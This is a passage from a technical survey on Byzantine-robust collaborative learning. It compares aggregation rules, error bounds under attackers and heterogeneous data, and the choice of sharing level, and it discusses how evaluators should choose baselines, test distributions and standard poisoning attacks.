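The choice of rule matters more when there are many parameters. Suppose there are d uncorrelated parameters, each with variance σ². In the same units, the lone agent's error is d and the all-honest error is d/n. Zhu and colleagues show that the best rules add an attack term of order ε, however large d is. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can add a term of order εd, because attackers can bias every coordinate a little at once. With 100 parameters, 20 agents and ε = 0.1, the error is 100 alone, 5 with all agents honest, about 5.1 with the best rules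 and about 15 with the coordinate-wise rules. The best rules therefore recover 99.9% of the gain from collaboration, and the coordinate-wise rules recover 89%.

Filtering, one of the better rules, finds the direction in which the reports vary most and removes or down-weights those that lie far out along it. An attacker that is slightly wrong in every coordinate can stand out in that direction. The drawback is that computing how all the coordinates vary together takes much more work than computing a median.

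### When more agents stop helping

Under the lighter-tail rate, the squared error with N agents is 1/N + ε² in units of σ²/m. If the corruption fraction ε stays fixed as the group grows, 1/N shrinks but ε² does not. The two terms are equal at N = 1/ε², which is 100 agents when ε is 0.1. Adding more agents beyond that point can at most halve the squared error.

| Agents, a tenth of them Byzantine | All-honest error | Error under attack | Share on squared error | Share on the root |
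|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 99% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 99% | 91% |

On squared error, the share of the gain recovered stays at 99% throughout, although with 1,000 agents the attack makes the error 11 times as large as in the all-honest run. The share is high because the lone agent's error is far larger than that of either collaborative run. For a large group, an evaluator should therefore also report the ratio of the attacked error to the honest error.

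The limit beyond which extra agents help little depends strongly on ε, the fraction of agents that are Byzantine. It is about 25 agents when ε is 0.2 and about 10,000 when ε is 0.01. Allouah and colleagues simulate mean estimation with 600 agents, 100 of them attackers, which is far above the limit of 36 for that fraction. If only the variance is bounded, the error is 1/N + ε and the limit is lower, at N = 1/ε, or 10 agents when ε is 0.1.

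None of this applies if newcomers are more trustworthy than the existing members. If a group with two attackers grows from 20 agents to 200 and no more attackers join, ε falls to 0.01 and the error under attack falls from 0.06 to 0.0051. In a large collaboration, screening new members carefully can therefore help more than recruiting more of them.

The same limit holds for training with stochastic gradients, as Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved. In their model, every machine draws one new sample per step, and the question is how many samples each machine needs before the loss is within a distance e of its minimum. For convex losses the answer is of order

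1/(e²n) + ε²/e²,

up to logarithms and a smaller term, and they prove a matching lower bound. Take e = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, with constants dropped. A machine alone needs 10,000 samples. In a group of 100 machines, each needs 200, and in a group of 1,000, each needs 110. The number never falls below 100, so collaboration can reduce the samples per machine by a factor of 100 at most. Results for Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning, follow a similar pattern.

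The algorithm reaches this rate by tracking each machine over the whole run. An honest machine's errors tend to cancel over many steps, while the errors of a machine that pushes in one direction add up. The server excludes any machine whose average gradient has drifted further than an honest machine's noise could explain. The proof assumes that the noise in a single gradient has a fixed maximum size, which is a stronger condition than bounded variance.

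### Why it helps to know who sent what

Results for mean estimation and convex losses don't cover most classifiers. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies a much wider range of problems, in which a learner receives whole datasets from n sources and chooses a model from a given class. The only requirement is that, with enough data, the average loss on the sample is close to the expected loss for every model in the class at once. The paper measures excess risk, which is the expected loss of the chosen model minus that of the best model in the class.

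Konstantinov and colleagues first show that a learner cannot simply pool all the data and train with a robust method. Suppose 20 agents hold 100 examples each, and two of the agents are malicious. One kind of input makes up a ninth of the honest data, or 200 of 1,800 examples. The attackers fill their own 200 examples with this input and give it the opposite label. The pool then has 200 examples of the input with each label, and a learner that ignores which agent supplied each example cannot tell which label is right. More data from every agent would not help, because both counts would grow together. They prove that any learner that ignores the agents' identities can face a case like this. With a tenth of the agents corrupted, its error rate exceeds 1.4% with a probability of more than 1 in 20, no matter how much data there is, even though a perfect classifier exists.

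The tie disappears once the learner knows where each example came from. Each honest agent holds about 11 examples of the disputed input, all with the same label, so 18 sources support one answer and two support the other. The method of Konstantinov and colleagues generalises this comparison:

1. For each pair of sources, it finds the largest difference in average loss that any model in the class can produce between the two datasets.
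2. It trusts a source if this difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. It merges the data from all trusted sources and trains on them in the ordinary way.

A malicious source can still pass this test, but only if its data resemble those of at least one honest source, which limits the harm. If less than half of the sources are malicious, the excess risk is of order

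1/√((n − f)m) + (f/n)/√m,

compared with 1/√m for an agent alone, in the common case where sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. With 20 agents and two attackers, this is about 0.34 of the lone agent's rate. The learner does not need to know f, and it pays almost nothing for robustness when all the sources are honest. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that every honest party benefits from sharing its data if the malicious fraction is reasonably small.

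How small the fraction of attackers must be for collaboration to help depends on constants that the rate leaves out. With f attackers among n agents, the theorem's error bound is the sum of 2/√(n − f) from the honest data and 6f/n from the attack, in units where the same analysis gives a lone agent a bound of 2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for two attackers among 20 agents is 1.07, about half the lone agent's. For five attackers it is 2.02, so the theorem no longer guarantees any benefit from collaboration, even though the method is still robust. The actual error may be much lower than these bounds.

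Knowing which source each example came from does not help if each source has too little data. An attacker can choose an input so rare that only about a fraction ε of the honest agents see it, and have an equal number of malicious agents label it differently. Konstantinov and colleagues apply the rare-value argument to labels in this way to prove that the excess risk can be of order ε/m however many sources there are. At a fixed corruption fraction, agents therefore each need more data, not just more peers, to come arbitrarily close to the best model.

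The two practical obstacles are that the learner has to see the raw datasets, which hospitals often cannot share, and that it has to search over all models in the class to compare two sources. Konstantinov and colleagues stress that their analysis is purely statistical and ignores how much computation the learner needs.

### A possible price in computation

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, examined this cost in a related problem. The n users may see different kinds of input, but the same rule determines the correct label for all of them, and each honest user needs a classifier that is accurate on its own inputs. Qiao measures the "overhead", which is the number of samples that all users together must provide, divided by the number needed to train for a single user. Learning separately has an overhead of n. If everyone is honest, collaboration reduces it to the order of ln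 n. If a fraction η of the users are malicious, the overhead is

O(ηn + ln n),

provided that n is at most proportional to the complexity of the class of classifiers. With constants dropped, 20 users with η = 0.1 have an overhead of 5 instead of 20, and 1,000 users have one of 107 instead of 1,000. The saving thus levels off at about a factor of 1/η, or 10, much earlier than the factor of 100 in mean estimation with lighter tails.

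The algorithm works in rounds. It searches for a group of at least 90% of the remaining users whose examples all fit one classifier, then tests that classifier on fresh examples from each user. In each round, the classifier is accurate for at least half of the remaining users, who accept it and leave. When the possible attackers exceed a tenth of the remaining users, they all learn alone. With 20 users and two possible attackers, this can happen after one round, with up to ten users left to learn alone. The overhead would then be at least 10 rather than 5, so here too the constants matter more than the rate.

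No algorithm can avoid the term ηn. Suppose only one honest user has informative data, and every malicious user imitates that user with a different, invented labelling rule. The learner cannot distinguish the honest user from the imitators, so it has to collect enough samples to learn a classifier for each of these users.

Searching for a consistent group takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of users. With 20 users, there are only 211 groups of 18 or more, which are easy to search, but with 200 users there are more than 10²⁷ groups of 180 or more. Qiao conjectured that no efficient algorithm can do much better than learning separately unless the number of attackers stays very small. Finding a consistent group is at least as hard as finding a large set of mutually connected points in a network, which is hard even to approximate. This supports the conjecture but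 doesn't prove it, because a different kind of algorithm might avoid the search. The conjecture does not extend to the convex problems of Alistarh and colleagues, whose algorithm is efficient.

### Applying the bounds to a neural network

These results can't be used to predict how much of the gain a particular network will keep, partly because real experiments rarely satisfy their conditions. Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, 5% of which had swapped labels. Such a classifier has at least 7,840 parameters, so their theorem for the median would require more than 31,000 machines. The median nevertheless reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for plain averaging without attackers. The theorem does not explain this result or guarantee a similar one against a stronger attack.

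The theorems give even weaker guarantees for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. The model at that point may be much worse than one an agent would find by training alone, so the guarantee does not show that any of the gain is recovered.

The rule with the best proven rate is not always the best in practice either. Zhu and colleagues split images at random among 100 agents, 20 of them malicious, and compared robust rules under several attacks. Their variants that first average the updates in random groups have the best proven rates but did worse than simpler filtering. To make filtering practical, they had to apply it to blocks of 1,000 parameters at a time, a procedure the theorem doesn't cover.

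Comparing upper bounds can suggest that agents with identical data distributions should not collaborate. Ye and colleagues analysed peer-to-peer training in which each agent computes its gradient from one random example per step. Their bound on the generalization error under attack includes a term that does not shrink as the datasets grow, while their bound for an agent training alone falls towards zero. They conclude that cooperation is "not necessary" when the data distributions are identical. Konstantinov and colleagues instead conclude that it benefits every honest party.

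Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of algorithm. A gradient from a single example is equally noisy whether the agent holds 100 examples or a million, so collecting more data does not reduce the noise that can mask an attack. In Yin and colleagues' method, each agent computes its gradient from all its data, so the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. Ye and colleagues' conclusion also depends on an upper bound that stays above zero, which does not prove that the error itself does. They do recommend cooperation when agents have little data and their distributions differ widely, but under attack, those differences also add an error that larger datasets do not remove. An evaluator can test the effect of gradient noise directly by repeating the attacked run with larger batches.

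The theory also cannot replace a missing baseline. Yin and colleagues trained a small neural network on ten machines, each holding 6,000 images, and made one malicious. Plain averaging reached 94.3% accuracy without the attack. Under attack, the trimmed mean reached 90.7% and the median 87.4%. They did not train a network on one machine's images alone. If such a network reached 80%, the trimmed mean would have kept 75% of the gain and the median 52%. If it reached 90%, the trimmed mean would have kept 16%, and an honest machine would have done better alone than with the median.

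## When honest agents' data differ, sharing can be worse than training alone

When all honest agents sample the same distribution, larger datasets bring their updates closer together, which makes harmful updates easier to detect. When the distributions differ, the honest updates stay apart however much data each agent collects, so attackers can keep disguising harmful updates as honest differences. Even without an attack, the group's average may be wrong for a particular agent.

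### An unusual honest agent can look like an attacker

A server cannot tell an attacker from an honest agent with unusual data, whose update may be the most informative of the round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses this in a "mimic" attack, in which all the Byzantine agents copy the update of one honest agent. An aggregation rule cannot filter out the copies without also losing the original, and if it keeps them, it counts that agent's data several times.

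They tested the attack on 25 agents, five of them Byzantine. They sorted images of handwritten digits by label before dividing them among the honest agents, so nearly all of an agent's images showed the same digit. Plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy under the attack, centred clipping 91.5%, the geometric median 78.9%, the coordinate-wise median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. When they divided the images at random instead, every rule reached at least 90%. On the sorted data, most of the defences reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Extra copies of an honest update barely change an average, but Krum and the medians can ignore most of what the other agents contribute.

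These rules can discard honest data even when nobody attacks. If just over half of the agents hold the value 1 and the others hold −1, the mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. In a test with 20 honest agents and some digits much rarer than others, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median only 80.4%, because the model trained with the median learned only the most common digits. Larger batches do not help, because they reduce the noise in each update but not the differences between agents. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, the median's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6% without an attack, and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack.

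### The error that more data does not remove

Bucketing reduces the damage, but no method can remove it entirely. The size of the remaining error depends on how much the honest agents' gradients differ. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss of agent i on its own data, and L_H(θ) the average loss of the honest agents. The usual measure of heterogeneity is a constant G such that, for every θ,

(1/(n − f)) Σ_{i honest} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G².

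G² is an upper limit on the spread of the honest agents' gradients around their average. Part of this spread comes from the random sampling of examples and shrinks as the datasets grow, but the part that comes from differences between the agents' distributions remains.

A small example shows why this leaves a permanent error. Twenty agents, two of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter θ. An agent's loss is ½(θ − c)², where c is the value that suits its data best. Sixteen agents report c = 0, two report c = 9, and another two report c = 0. There are two possible explanations:

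- The two agents that report 9 are honest and have unusual data, while two of those that report 0 are lying. The best value for the 18 honest agents is then their average, which is 1.
- The two agents that report 9 are lying. The best value for the honest agents is then 0.

The reports are the same in both cases, so any answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. In the first case, the honest gradients have a spread of 8, so G² = 8, and the unavoidable squared error of 0.25 is G²/32. For general n and f, the same construction gives

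¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²,

which is of order (f/n)G² when attackers are a small minority. Nothing in the example is noisy. Each agent already knows its own loss exactly, so more examples or more training steps would change nothing. Nor would a record of who sent what, which helps when honest noise averages out over time, because a liar that consistently plays an unusual agent looks the same in every round.

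Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove the corresponding limit for the loss. If the honest loss has curvature of at least μ everywhere, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below G²/(8μ) · f/(n − 2f). Gaucher and colleagues show that gradient descent with a good robust rule comes within a constant factor of this limit. With 20 agents, two of them attackers, the limit is 0.016 G²/μ, while the guarantee for a variant of centred clipping is 0.29 G²/μ, about 18 times as much.

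For some common problems, no finite G exists. If one agent's loss is ½θ² and another's is constant, their gradients are θ and 0, and the spread, θ²/4, grows without limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* therefore lets the spread grow with the average gradient, up to G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖². Under this assumption, no method can tolerate a corruption fraction of 1/(2 + B²) or more, whereas the limit was previously one half. With B² = 3, the limit is one fifth. The factor f/(n − 2f) also becomes f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which for the same B² and three attackers among 20 agents is 0.6 instead of 0.21. A rule that fails well below one half therefore doesn't necessarily have a bug.

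The permanent error disappears if G = 0, meaning one model minimises every honest agent's loss at once. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that networks with many more parameters than they need usually come close to this. They prove that when G = 0, training reaches the optimum despite attackers if B² is small enough relative to the corruption fraction. But their result is about the training loss, and a network that fits every agent's training examples can still do badly on new ones. The result also cannot help if two hospitals label the same scan differently.

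All these limits measure the distance from the best model for the honest group, which need not be the best model for any of its members. In the example where the unusual agents are honest, the best value is 1 for the group, but 0 for 16 of the honest agents and 9 for the other two. Each of them would do better training alone than using the exact average over all honest agents.

### How much an agent should share

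An agent can also share partially. In their 2024 study of personalised learning, Allouah and colleagues let each honest agent minimise a mixture of its own loss and the honest group's,

(1 − λ) Lᵢ(θ) + λ L_H(θ),

where λ is the collaboration level. At λ = 0 the agent trains alone, and at λ = 1 it accepts the group's objective completely. In practice, the agent replaces the group's gradient with the output of a robust rule.

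They first analyse the estimation of a mean. Agent i has m samples with variance σ² and wants to know its own true mean μᵢ. It combines its sample average ŷᵢ with the output of a robust rule F:

yᵢ = (1 − λ) ŷᵢ + λ F(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ).

The error has three sources: sampling noise, the distance between the agent's true mean and the group's, and the error of the robust rule. Write h for the number of honest agents, μ̄ for the average of their true means, and Δ² for the average squared distance of those means from μ̄. If F is (f, κ)-robust, the expected squared error is at most

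3(1 − 1/h)(σ²/m)[λ²(κ + 1) − 2λ + h/(h − 1)] + 3λ²(‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κΔ²).

The factor 3 comes from bounding the square of a sum of three terms by three times the sum of their squares. The value of λ that minimises the bound is

λ* = (1 − 1/h)(σ²/m) / [(κ + 1)(1 − 1/h)(σ²/m) + ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κΔ²].

An agent should therefore share more when its own estimate is noisy, and less when its mean is far from the group's or the aggregation rule is weak. Even if all the means are equal, λ* is at most 1/(1 + κ), because the attackers add error to the group's estimate.

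The default simulation adds f = 100 Byzantine agents to the 500 honest ones described earlier, so n = 600. In the notation used here, m = 20, σ = 15 and the standard deviation between the honest agents' true means is σ_h = 2. An agent alone therefore has an expected squared error of σ²/m = 11.25. For κ, Allouah and colleagues use the smallest value possible for any rule, f/(n − 2f) = 100/400 = 0.25. Replacing the squared distances by their typical value of σ_h² = 4 gives

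λ* = 11.25/(1.25 · 11.25 + 4 + 0.25 · 4) = 11.25/19.06 ≈ 0.59.

The same calculation shows how the recommended level changes with the setting.

| Setting | κ | Predicted λ |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 100 attackers, σ_h = 2 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| No attackers | 0 | 0.74 |
| 150 attackers | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Identical true means, σ_h = 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| More varied means, σ_h = 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In the simulation, the attackers flipped the sign of their reports, and the honest agents used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. Over 20 runs, the best λ followed the same trends as the formula. With 150 attackers, a well-chosen λ gave half the error of an agent working alone.

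The bound does not establish that benefit, since at λ = 0.59 in the default setting it equals 13.9, more than the 11.25 an agent achieves alone. It is still useful for choosing λ because its shape resembles that of the true error.

### When even an honest average loses

Without attackers, the comparison needs no bound, because the errors can be calculated exactly. The honest average has an expected squared error of (1 − 1/h)σ_h² + σ²/(hm) for an agent's own mean, so it loses to training alone whenever

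σ_h² > σ²/m.

With 20 samples per agent, the honest average is worse than training alone once σ_h exceeds about 3.4. At σ_h = 4, an agent's error is 16.0 with the honest average and 11.25 alone. This threshold does not depend on the number of agents, so adding more cannot make the average better than training alone. Collecting more data per agent makes full sharing less attractive, because an agent's own estimate improves while its distance from the group stays the same. At σ_h = 2, the honest average has a larger error than training alone once each agent has more than 56 samples.

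Sharing starts to hurt some agents at a much lower σ_h than the level at which it raises the average error. At σ_h = 2, full honest sharing cuts the average error by nearly two thirds, but about 9% of agents have true means more than 3.35 from the group mean and would do better training alone.

An attack lowers the threshold only slightly. If the 100 attackers all send huge positive values and the server takes the median, full sharing becomes worse than training alone at σ_h ≈ 3.15 instead of 3.35. In this setting, the differences between honest agents matter more than the attack. An evaluator who compared only the attacked collaboration with the independent baseline could easily blame the attackers for a loss that would have occurred without them.

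Partial sharing remains useful beyond the threshold. At σ_h = 4 with no attackers, λ = 0.41 gives an error of 6.6, compared with 11.25 for training alone and 16.0 for full averaging. The honest reference therefore needs a well-chosen λ too. At σ_h = 2, partial sharing through the median reaches an error of about 3.5 under the attack with huge values. That is 107% of the gain from full honest averaging, which wrongly suggests that the attack helped. Honest agents that also choose their best λ reach 2.97, and the median keeps 94% of their gain.

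Experiments on real learning tasks also show that differences between agents' data can by themselves make collaboration worse than training alone. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that when agents' data differed strongly, both federated training and training on the pooled data did worse than local training. Most methods designed to personalise the shared model also failed to beat local training.

### A threshold for classifiers

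For classification, Allouah and colleagues derive a condition under which their formula recommends no sharing at all. It uses two further quantities. The pseudo-dimension P measures the flexibility of the class of models, and for linear classifiers it is roughly the number of parameters. The discrepancy Φ limits how much any model's expected loss can differ between the agent's distribution and the honest group's. After enough training steps, and with many honest agents, their bound on the agent's excess loss is approximately

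Aλ² + 2Φλ + 4(1 − λ)β/√m,

where A is proportional to κG² and β is roughly √P. The terms represent the harm from attackers, the mismatch between the agent and the group, and the overfitting that remains because the agent still relies partly on its own few examples. Setting the derivative to zero and dropping constants and logarithms gives

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²),

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. If Φ exceeds √(P/m), the agent should train alone.

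For a linear classifier with ten parameters and Φ = 0.15, sharing is worthwhile with 100 examples per agent, because √(P/m) is 0.32. With 1,000 examples √(P/m) falls to 0.10, and by the formula training alone is better. Attackers do not change this threshold, but when Φ is below it, they reduce the optimal amount of sharing. If G² = 1 and each agent has 100 examples, by the formula full sharing is best when a tenth of the agents are Byzantine, and λ ≈ 0.55 is best when three tenths are.

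This threshold is less certain than the one for full averaging. In mean estimation, the error from mismatch grows with λ², so a little sharing adds almost no error and the best λ is never exactly zero. The classification bound adds 2Φλ, which is significant even for small λ. That term is a worst case over all models in the class, and the actual added error may be much lower. The analysis also assumes strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. A large Φ is therefore a good reason to test independent training carefully, but some sharing may still do better.

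### Tests with up to nine attackers among 20 agents

Allouah and colleagues tested these predictions on two datasets, each divided among 20 agents. They trained a logistic regression to detect phishing websites and a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits. They varied the number of attackers (up to nine), the number of examples per agent and the differences in class proportions between agents. The defence was again mixing followed by a trimmed mean, and the attackers flipped signs. Each agent's test set had the same class proportions as its training set, so the scores measured how well the model worked for that agent. The results are averages over five runs.

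With nine attackers among the 20 agents, full sharing gave accuracy below 50% on the agents' own test data, which is worse than random guessing on the two-class phishing task. This failure is unsurprising because no aggregation rule can have a κ below 9/2 = 4.5 with nine attackers. The lowest possible κ is 0.21 with three attackers and 0.75 with six.

The best collaboration level depended on how much data the agents had. When digit images were scarce and there were three or six attackers, partial sharing did better than full sharing or independent training. When local datasets were larger, less sharing was better. In the phishing experiments, as the agents' datasets grew, independent training overtook full robust sharing at a smaller fraction of attackers. This agrees with the formula, in which √(P/m) falls as m increases.

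The independent runs may look worse than they should, because the experiments used one step size and one number of training steps per dataset for every λ, with no separate tuning for training alone. Partial sharing may also look better than it should, because the best λ was chosen afterward from the test results. A real agent would have to choose λ from its own validation data or use a method that sets it during training.

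### The case for cooperating when data differ

Ye and colleagues always recommend cooperation when there are no attackers. Under attack, they recommend it when the agents' distributions differ strongly and each agent has few examples, but not when the distributions are identical. This seems to contradict the results above.

Their argument compares two upper bounds on the generalization error (the gap between the loss on new data and on training data). Suppose N honest agents hold m examples each. Let D² be the squared distance between the initial model and the best fit to the relevant training data, and s² the variance of a gradient computed from one example. With constants and logarithms dropped, the bounds are

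cooperating under attack: (D² + s² + G²)/(μNm) + (4ρ²N + χ²)(s² + G²)

training alone: (D² + s²)/(μm) + Φ.

In a peer-to-peer network, the constant ρ limits how far the robust rule's output can stray from a weighted average of the honest neighbours' models, and χ measures how unequally the honest agents influence the group under that rule. Cooperation divides by N the part of the error that depends on sample size, but adds a permanent term caused by the attackers. Training alone avoids that term but has its own permanent term, Φ, because the agent's data do not represent the whole group.

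If the distributions are identical, Φ = 0 and training alone has no permanent term. Φ is large when they differ strongly, so cooperation may then have the smaller bound, but the attack term also grows with heterogeneity, through G². Cooperation has the smaller permanent term only if (4ρ²N + χ²)(s² + G²) < Φ, and the analysis omits the constants needed to check this for a particular rule.

Even with all the constants, comparing upper bounds would not show which option is better. Suppose an agent's true error is 0.1 alone and 0.2 when cooperating, and the upper bounds are 0.5 and 0.3. Both bounds are correct, but choosing the option with the lower bound doubles the agent's error. Proving that cooperation is better would require an upper bound on the error when cooperating that is below a lower bound on the error when training alone.

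Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten agents, two of them Byzantine, in a random network where each pair had a 70% chance of being connected. The agents trained a linear classifier on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, split extremely unevenly with a concentration parameter of 0.01. If each digit's images are divided among ten agents with this parameter, two random images of the same digit go to the same agent about 92% of the time. One randomly chosen honest agent trained alone, and its generalization error was much larger than that of the agents that cooperated using three robust rules.

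The test makes this result almost inevitable, because an agent that has seen only one or two digits cannot recognise the other eight or nine. Generalization error also doesn't measure final performance. A model that never moves from its random starting point does equally badly on training and new data, so its generalization error is close to zero. The experiment would be more informative if it also included test accuracy and results for every honest agent training alone.

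### The agent's own data or everyone's

The two studies can both be right because they test models on different distributions. Allouah and colleagues test each agent's model on that agent's own distribution, so differences between agents make the group's information less relevant. Ye and colleagues test every model on the average distribution of the honest agents, which a single agent's data represents less well when agents differ.

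In mean estimation, the effect has a simple form. The reduction in expected squared error from full honest sharing is

- (1 − 1/h)(σ²/m − σ_h²) if the target is the agent's own mean;
- (1 − 1/h)(σ²/m + σ_h²) if the target is the mean of the honest group.

The gains on the two targets differ only in the sign before σ_h², so heterogeneity reduces one by exactly as much as it increases the other. The table applies this to the simulation setting and adds the case where the 100 attackers send huge positive values and the server takes the median.

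| σ_h | Target | Agent alone | Honest average | Median under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both means are the same | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 2 | The agent's own mean | 11.25 | 4.01 | 5.0 |
| 2 | The group's mean | 15.24 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4 | The agent's own mean | 11.25 | 15.99 | 17.8 |
| 4 | The group's mean | 27.22 | 0.02 | 1.8 |

At σ_h = 4, an agent estimating its own mean should not use the group's estimate, even if the whole group is honest. An agent estimating the group's mean should use it even under attack, because this cuts its error by 93%. The permanent error of order (f/n)G² is present in both cases. It is small compared with the error of an agent estimating the group's mean alone, which is of order G² or more. But for an agent estimating its own mean, it adds to the difference between the two means, which is already large enough to make sharing worse than training alone.

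The studies also differ in the kind of heterogeneity they consider. To simplify their bounds, Ye and colleagues assume that one model fits the whole group's distribution perfectly, with zero expected loss. If losses cannot be negative, that model is also perfect for every honest agent. Agents may then have different examples but not conflicting needs, as when one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly adults but the same diagnostic rule works for both. In mean estimation, the needs do conflict, because no single number can equal several different means. An evaluator should check which case applies by comparing a well-trained all-honest model with the best local model on each agent's own test data. If the all-honest model scores as high for every agent, there is little sign of conflict.

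### Choosing the test distribution

The test data should resemble the cases the model will be used on. For a hospital deciding whether to join, these are usually its own new patients. If the group will release one model for all its sites, the test should cover every site, and the evaluators should decide explicitly whether each site or each patient counts equally. A model meant for new hospitals should be tested on data from hospitals that took no part in training, because even the average of the participants may not represent the new hospitals.

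Many uses fall between these cases, for example when a hospital expects its patient population to change. Suppose a fraction w of an agent's future cases will come from the group's distribution and the rest from its own. In mean estimation, the gain from full honest sharing is then proportional to

σ²/m + (2w − 1)σ_h².

With σ_h = 4 and 20 samples per agent, this is positive once w exceeds about 15%. Sharing can therefore help even an agent that will mostly see its own kind of case.

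Accuracy on an agent's own data can be misleading when class proportions differ between agents. In the sorted-digit experiment of Karimireddy and colleagues, an agent that always answered with its most common digit would score close to 100% on test data like its own, but about 10% on a test with all ten digits. The 64.3% that the median reached under the mimic attack would be a heavy loss compared with the first score and a large gain compared with the second. Evaluators should include this constant answer as a baseline and report accuracy for each class separately. Otherwise, an agent that trains alone may score high only because its test was easy.

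The evaluator should fix whichever test distribution they choose before seeing the results and use it for every run. If the data allow it, it is best to score every model on both distributions and report both results for each honest agent. The common test should include only the honest agents' distributions, since otherwise its content would change with the choice of attackers.

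## Choosing the attacks and the number of attackers

A recovery figure applies only to the attack used to measure it, and under a weak attack almost any rule appears to keep the gain. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* compares seven rules on 20 agents, six of them Byzantine, that learn to recognise handwritten digits. When the attackers sent random noise, every rule reached 94% to 97% accuracy. Under the most damaging of six attacks, accuracy fell to 86.8% with the coordinate-wise median and to 9.6% with the geometric median, which is no better than guessing.

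Suppose an agent would reach 80% alone and 97% in the all-honest run. Under noise, the geometric median then recovers 96% of this 17-point gain and the coordinate-wise median recovers 86%. Under each rule's worst attack, the coordinate-wise median recovers 40% of the gain, while the geometric median leaves the agent 70 points below what it would reach alone. An evaluator who tested only noise would therefore choose the geometric median, despite its much worse result under its worst attack.

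### What the standard attacks test

In a **random noise** attack, attackers replace their updates with random vectors. These point in no particular direction, and most rules discard them if they are long. This attack tests robustness to crashes and corrupted transmissions, but not to attackers who choose their updates strategically.

In a **label-flipping** attack, the attackers follow the protocol but train on wrong labels, for example by relabelling each digit y as 9 − y. Their updates are real gradients, so the test resembles a hospital mislabelling its data by accident. The attack is often mild, but *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports that it reduced some robust rules to about 1% accuracy on images from 100 classes.

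In a **sign-flipping** attack, each attacker computes an honest update and sends its negative. The false update has the same length as the honest one, so a filter based only on length cannot detect it.

**Inner-product manipulation.** Attackers send −ε times the average honest update, an idea that goes back to *Fall of Empires* (2019). The aim is to turn the aggregate against the honest direction, so that training climbs the loss instead of descending it. Plain averaging then returns the honest average multiplied by

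((n − f) − εf)/n,

which becomes negative only when ε exceeds (n − f)/f. With six attackers among 20 agents, that threshold is 2.3. Malkani used ε = 0.5, which would leave plain averaging with 55% of the honest step in this example. The comparison of seven rules used vectors seven times as long as the honest average, which would turn the step into −140% of the honest one. Two papers can therefore report results for "inner-product manipulation" and mean very different tests, so an evaluation has to state ε.

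In the **"A little is enough"** attack, attackers send the honest mean minus z honest standard deviations in each coordinate. With a small z, the false values lie within the normal spread of the honest ones, so the attack tests whether many small shifts add up. It needs care in small groups, because the standard formula gives a harmless z = 0 for one attacker among four or six agents, and some versions leak the attacker's own honest update to the group.

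The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the seven rules when six of the 20 agents are attackers and half of the training data is sorted by label. Bit flipping is a form of sign flipping, and in the mimic attack all attackers copy one honest agent. The paper proves that the Huber rule is equivalent to centred clipping. It also proposes the truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores every update outside a certain radius.

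| Attack | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Krum | Huber | Truncated-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.6 | 94.5 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Label flipping | 94.6 | 92.9 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Bit flipping | 91.1 | 82.7 | 9.6 | 50.3 | 9.8 | 95.4 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 86.8 | 75.4 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 96.4 |
| A little is enough | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
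| Mimic | 92.4 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 95.0 |

No single attack is the worst for every rule, and the worst attack on a given rule can change with the task. With four Byzantine agents out of 25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the geometric median's accuracy fell to 53.3% under "a little is enough", the worst attack on it, but only to 62.3% under bit flipping.

These attacks all aim to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor attack instead teaches the model to misclassify only inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. It barely changes ordinary test accuracy, so recovering a high share of the gain is no evidence that a method is safe against backdoors.

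### The worst result, and an attack fitted to the rule

The evaluator should report the lowest score over several attacks, because an attacker who knows the aggregation rule can choose the attack that lowers its score most. The scores for independent training and the honest references don't depend on the attack, so the attack that gives the lowest score also gives the lowest share of the gain recovered.

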